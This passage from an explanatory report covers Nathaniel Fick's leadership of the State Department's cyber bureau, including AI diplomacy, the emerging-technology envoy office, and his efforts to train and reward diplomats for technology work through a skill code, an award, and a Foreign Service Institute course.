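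On AI, the department relied mostly on voluntary commitments. Fifteen companies had made safety promises to the White House in 2023, and the G7 had turned similar ideas into a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. The department wanted more countries and companies to accept the code. It was also gathering support for a declaration covering all military uses of AI, not only autonomous weapons. The department warned that governments would not have "the luxury of time" they had enjoyed with earlier technologies.

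The department listed early signs of progress to watch for, such as agreement on principles for responsible AI and more practical UN talks on cybersecurity, but set no numerical targets or deadlines. The bureau's break-up began fourteen months after the strategy's release. Experts told Cybersecurity Dive that the break-up would probably cause digital solidarity to disintegrate.

### The emerging-technology office

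In January 2023 the department opened the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, known as S/TECH, to lead its diplomacy on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. Fick later presented the office as a refinement of the bureau's design, although Blinken had already planned for the envoy in 2021. Fick thought Congress had been right to create the bureau first and improve it afterwards.

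GAO said in a January 2024 report that the envoy's office reported to the deputy secretary through Fick, but in April 2025 testimony it said the office reported directly to the secretary of state. GAO did not explain the difference. Fick's own descriptions fit the earlier account, since he told foreign journalists in May 2024 that his role covered "cyber, digital, and emerging tech". If the later account is correct for his time in office, he could coordinate AI policy with the envoy but not direct it.

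The division of work was also unclear. Bureau officials told GAO that the bureau handled broad cyber and digital topics while S/TECH built partnerships on emerging technology, but that the two overlapped where AI policy met wider questions of internet governance. Either could handle labels for AI-generated media, for example.

Fick's responsibilities also included AI diplomacy with China. In May 2024, members of his team met Chinese officials in Geneva for talks on AI safety that Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to hold. Fick hoped the talks would open a channel for cooperation on problems such as climate change and food production while the two countries competed elsewhere.

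In July 2025 the department dismissed all five of the office's civil servants, three people familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. Some Foreign Service officers remained, but their future was unclear.

### Fick's views on AI

In April 2023 Fick told the Defense Writers Group that AI was "fundamentally different" from other emerging technologies. He said that a great firewall does not help anyone build a better firewall, but a capable AI system does help build a more capable one, so an early lead grows and a country that falls behind may never catch up. In late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, which supports his claim that AI helps build better AI. But the best Chinese open models are only months behind the strongest American ones, so catching up is not yet impossible.

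Fick concluded that governments had to agree on norms early. He compared AI to military drones. When the United States had a monopoly on drones, he had argued for rules it would still accept once others had them too. As with drones, he saw little chance of stopping AI from spreading. This is in tension with his warning about unassailable leads, which gives governments a reason to race before they agree on rules.

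Some academics and think tanks had proposed a new club of 12 or 15 "techno-democracies" to set such rules. Fick found the idea appealing but opposed it because he thought it would lead to arguments over membership. He also said that governments create new bodies and never close old ones. He preferred to work through existing organisations such as the OECD, a policy forum of mostly wealthy countries, where the United States and Britain had recently launched a Global Forum on Technology.

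Fick admitted that broad groups have more legitimacy but usually move more slowly, which was a serious drawback given his timetable. In an interview at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, he said the United States had less than a year to establish governance for generative AI, according to The Record's *State Dept cyber ambassador calls for new AI regulations*.

By January 2024 Fick was putting innovation first. On Microsoft's podcast *Tools and Weapons*, he named AI governance as one of his main goals for the year and said guardrails were important, but "the most essential thing" was to preserve the benefits of the American innovation economy. He wanted a middle course between the hands-off approach of earlier decades and the heavier regulation that he blamed for weak growth elsewhere. The host, Microsoft president Brad Smith, largely agreed with him and did not ask what should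 happen when a guardrail would slow innovation.

That May, Fick was also more hopeful than many about AI's effect on hacking. He told foreign journalists that AI would strengthen attackers but would also help defenders, for instance by helping programmers write software with far fewer bugs.

Fick returned to these subjects in a talk at Dartmouth College on 12 November 2025, ten months after leaving office. He said innovation was still his "north star" and that he wanted immigration and tax policy to support it, according to The Dartmouth's *Former U.S. ambassador-at-large Nathaniel Fick ’99 praises America’s ‘successful innovation economy’* (2025). He also called for a strong industrial policy and for voluntary commitments from technology companies on safety, security and trust, according to the Rockefeller Center's *Nathaniel Fick ’99 Discusses Cyber Threats, Military Career*. He rejected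 the idea that AI would let countries fight wars without killing people.

An audience member asked about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Fick answered that he was a "little queasy" about the power of technology companies, because the private economy lacks the checks and balances of the political system. That lack is a good reason to doubt the voluntary commitments he favoured, since a company may face no penalty for breaking them.

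## How diplomats were trained and rewarded for technology work

"I'm a short-timer as any political appointee is," Fick told the Defense Writers Group in April 2023. He said the bureau would succeed only if the career Foreign Service and civil service came to see technology work as important and rewarding. Officers who hope to become ambassadors look for posts that lead there. They would avoid technology posts if those did not, whatever the head of the cyber bureau said about their importance.

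By early 2024, Fick described the goal as a group of diplomats who would become "self-propagating", with expertise in embassies as well as in Washington. He told *Tools and Weapons* that this was the most essential thing he and the bureau's founding team could do.

### The military model and the skill code

Fick took his model from the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which reorganised the US armed forces. The services had worked badly together at Desert One, the failed attempt in 1980 to rescue American hostages in Iran, and in the 1983 invasion of Grenada. The act required officers to serve in a joint post, alongside officers from other services, before they could be promoted to general or admiral. In Fick's account, the weakest tenth of colonels and Navy captains had been hiding in joint posts until they could retire, and "overnight" the strongest tenth began to compete for those posts.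 He gave no data for these proportions and probably meant them as illustration.

The State Department's first step toward rewarding technology work was to create a skill code on 11 April 2023. Officers who spend a couple of years in a designated technology post get credit for it in their records. CyberScoop's *US plans to boost tech diplomats deployed to embassies* (2023) said the code could help diplomats advance. According to Federal News Network's *State Dept cyber bureau plans to add tech experts to every*, it would also eventually give the department a better count of its staff with these skills.

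The skill code is much weaker than the military rule, which creates a legal barrier to becoming a general for colonels who have never served in a joint post. A diplomat without the code can still rise. The code's value depends on the people who decide promotions and assignments, and they can still prefer an officer who spent the same two years on China or arms control. Fick called the code "the first step towards incentivizing people to seek out these jobs".

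A stricter rule requiring every future ambassador to complete a technology tour would have been hard to apply in 2023, because the department would have needed enough technology posts for all the officers with a realistic chance of promotion. The cyber bureau had only about 100 positions, and civil servants or outside recruits could fill many of them. The department would first have had to create more technology posts abroad.

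An opinion article in 19FortyFive, a defence and foreign-policy site, welcomed the skill code and the plan to put trained officers in embassies but called them "not sufficient". It argued that building a group of cyber experts large enough for the department's range of digital problems was "no small task".

In January 2024, GAO reported that the department was also setting up a way to identify cyber skills among all its staff, so that it could match people to jobs and offer them incentives. The skill code may have been part of this effort, but it covers only the Foreign Service, and the department also employs many civil servants. A register of skills across the department would be useful in an emergency, for instance if an embassy needed a telecoms specialist and the only one nearby was working on visas.

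### Choosing ambassadors and rewarding good work

At his 2022 confirmation hearing, Fick said he could imagine a future in which every credible candidate for ambassador understood technology. On *Tools and Weapons*, he said the department had already added language like this to its selection criteria. GAO also found that the department had added fluency in cyber topics to the criteria.

This measure came closest to Goldwater-Nichols because it linked technology to the job many career diplomats want most. But the military rule requires a period of service that can be verified from an officer's record, while a selection panel has to judge whether a candidate is fluent in cyber topics. Fick gave no example of a candidate who gained or lost a post because of the criterion. The department's internal criteria also do not bind presidents, who can nominate ambassadors from outside the career service,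 as Biden did with Fick. Congress wrote the joint-service rule into law, whereas a later secretary of state could drop the ambassador criterion without asking Congress.

The department also launched an annual award for achievement in technology diplomacy. Fick, who chaired the selection committee, called it the Keith Krach Technology Diplomacy Award, after a former under secretary of state who had run the software company DocuSign. Winners received what he described as "a meaningful cash award" and a handshake with the secretary of state. Civil servants, Foreign Service officers and local citizens employed by embassies were all eligible. Including local staff made sense because they often stay at an embassy longer than American officers do.

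The first winner was a young Foreign Service officer who had been serving in Albania during the Iranian cyberattack of 2022. According to Fick, the officer's quick and precise reports to Washington "almost single-handedly accelerated our response". Fick led the selection, so his praise is not independent, but it gives a good idea of what he wanted from diplomats. The officer had to understand what was happening and explain it well enough for Washington to send people who could repair Albania's networks.

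### The Foreign Service Institute course

The bureau designed a course in cyber and digital policy to teach this kind of judgement. Diplomats took it at the Foreign Service Institute, the department's school in Arlington, Virginia. The first sessions took place in 2022, according to a former State Department employee writing in the newsletter notsoforeignpolicy.

The department had already taught the subject in 2016, in a one-week cyber training under Chris Painter. According to Nextgov's *State's school for cyber* (2016), officials from the White House, the FBI and the Departments of State, Commerce and Homeland Security briefed the participants, who could choose the topics most relevant to their postings, such as encryption, the digital economy and norms for cyberspace. Painter told them that the field gave career officers an unusual chance to "actually help shape policy". Fick mainly added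 regular sessions and a target for the number of embassies they should serve.

Fick spoke to every class. He told *Tools and Weapons* that he began by assuring participants that the bureau wanted them to apply the skills they already had as diplomats, not to become software engineers or data scientists. He also wanted senior officials to stop joking that they left technology to their grandchildren, since nobody in the department would say the same about China.

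The course then covered the basics of the main technologies, the relevant international law and the human rights principles behind US policy. Participants discussed real cases and met people from companies and civil-society groups. Fick did not say how long the course lasted, nor did GAO in its account of it.

The early sessions had more applicants than places. In April 2023, Fick expected similar demand for upcoming sessions in Arlington and London, according to Federal News Network. The bureau's training strategy also called for regional workshops and a virtual companion course. In January 2024, the bureau was still working to put the material online for staff to use on demand. GAO's April 2025 testimony described the online version in much the same way, but it relied mainly on the earlier report.

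### A trained officer in every embassy

Fick's target for the course grew during his first year. In February 2023 he said he wanted a staff member with basic training in "every mission in the world that matters" within two years, according to The Washington Times. By April the target was to have one in every embassy by the end of 2024, and he said the bureau would "easily" meet it, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept to Deploy Global Cyber Officers by End of 2024* (2023). The broader target was easier to explain to Congress and did not imply to some ambassadors that their countries were unimportant.

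Fick said the institute had run the course four times in 2023 and would run it four times in 2024, which would "basically" achieve the goal. CyberScoop put the number of American embassies at 168, so eight sessions could cover them all if each session trained officers from about 21 embassies that did not yet have a trained officer.

The number of trainees passed 168 before the deadline. In autumn 2024 Fick told CyberScoop that the bureau had trained more than 200 cyber and digital officers, placed around the world. A bureau official told GAO that the number trained since 2023 had passed 250 by March 2025.

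The bureau trained enough people to meet the target, but these totals do not show whether it did. A large embassy might have sent three people to the course and a small one none, and some trainees may have been working in Washington or at consulates rather than embassies. The department has not published a count of embassies that had a trained officer at the end of 2024. GAO's 2025 testimony includes the target and the number of people trained, but not that count.

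The target was also much harder to keep meeting than to meet once, because Foreign Service officers change posts every few years. Even if all 168 embassies had a trained officer on 31 December 2024, some would have lost theirs by the following summer. With three-year tours, about 56 of the 168 officers would leave each year, and with two-year tours, 84 would. The department would have to replace each of them with somebody who had already taken the course, or train the successor.

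When officers rotate, they take their training to the next embassy, so one trained officer may influence several embassies over a career. This helps Fick's larger aim of changing the Foreign Service. But rotation also makes "one in every embassy" a poor measure of progress unless somebody tracks where the trained officers are. The skill code and the register could have helped with that tracking.

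The target also required only modest expertise from each officer. Fick described the goal as somebody with "some basic training and understanding". An officer could meet that standard and still spend most of the week on trade or politics. That might be enough in a quiet embassy, but a country recovering from a major attack would need more of the officer's time and help from specialists.

### Judging whether diplomats were ready

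In June 2024 Fick said the bureau's work should be judged by how well prepared diplomats were to understand digital issues and help other countries build their cyber defences (Livesay, 2024, *State Dept.’s Fick*). This is a better test than the number of trainees. He said the bureau needed clear criteria because "every nickel we spend is a taxpayer nickel."

According to GAO, the bureau surveyed proficiency levels in November 2022 and planned to repeat the survey regularly to measure changes. The bureau and the institute also surveyed participants after each training. Comparing the surveys could have shown whether diplomats were improving, but GAO reported no results. The public evidence on the course therefore consists mostly of attendance figures and Fick's own descriptions.

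Under the bureau's training strategy, a diplomat at the basic level should know the terminology of cyber and digital policy and understand how the issues affect American security, competitiveness and values. A short course can teach that. It can prepare an officer to recognise that a host government's choice of 5G supplier matters and to ask sensible questions about it, but not to assess the security of the equipment.

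Martin Libicki, a RAND Corporation researcher who taught cyber at the US Naval Academy, raised a similar doubt about the 2016 training. He told Nextgov that Foreign Service officers would not necessarily absorb everything in a one-week course. The planned follow-up workshops and online material were therefore probably as important as the course itself.

Congress has put more emphasis on technical skill. In a provision published by GovInfo, the government's official document service, it said that better knowledge of programming languages would help Foreign Service officers discuss cybersecurity with foreign audiences. Fick's approach seems more practical for most diplomats, who mainly negotiate and report and would rarely use programming skills. The department still needs some people with deep technical knowledge, and it has to recruit them or provide much longer training.

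### Keeping people with technical skills

Competition from private employers complicates training as well as hiring, because diplomats who become good at technology policy also become more attractive to technology companies. The skill code and the award both offered recognition, and the award included some money, but neither changed an officer's regular salary.

In the provision on programming, Congress also required the department to create positions in its personnel bureau solely for recruiting and retaining people with backgrounds in fields such as cybersecurity, engineering and AI. Another provision, also published by GovInfo, directs the head of the Foreign Service to expand fellowships for diplomats and civil servants, including at technology companies. A fellowship at a company lets employees work in the private sector without resigning, though it may also introduce them to a future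 employer.

The cyber bureau dealt with that risk by sponsoring fellowships for civil servants and Foreign Service officers at universities, think tanks and advisory organisations. One department employee, who wrote the notsoforeignpolicy article, won a year-long place that was due to start in August 2025, on condition of returning to the department for at least three years. This was a stronger commitment than the short course required, and it would give the department longer to benefit from the training.

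### Training after Fick's departure

At a House hearing in April 2025, three months after Fick left, GAO still listed having enough expertise among the bureau's challenges, "particularly in light of efforts to consolidate State's functions". William Keating of Massachusetts, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was attacking the federal workforce when it should have been recruiting and training staff, according to the hearing transcript, *Shaping the Future of Cyber Diplomacy* (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, 2025).

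Fick's incentives rested on the promise that technology work would be good for a diplomat's career, and the break-up of the bureau in July 2025 weakened that promise. Brian Street, a Foreign Service officer who had been the bureau's deputy director for communications and congressional relations, lost his job in the reorganisation. The fellowship winner, expecting cuts, withdrew and left the department in June 2025, and the department eliminated the winner's old office the next month. A diplomat considering a technology post would have noticed such cases, although the department also cut many jobs unrelated to technology.

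Public records do not establish whether the Foreign Service Institute still offered the course in late 2026, whether the department still used the skill code, the ambassador criterion and the award, or how many embassies had a trained officer. The reorganisation did not automatically end any of these measures. The institute is separate from the cyber bureau and could have continued the course, and the officers already trained worked for their embassies. But those officers could no longer turn to a single bureau in Washington for help.
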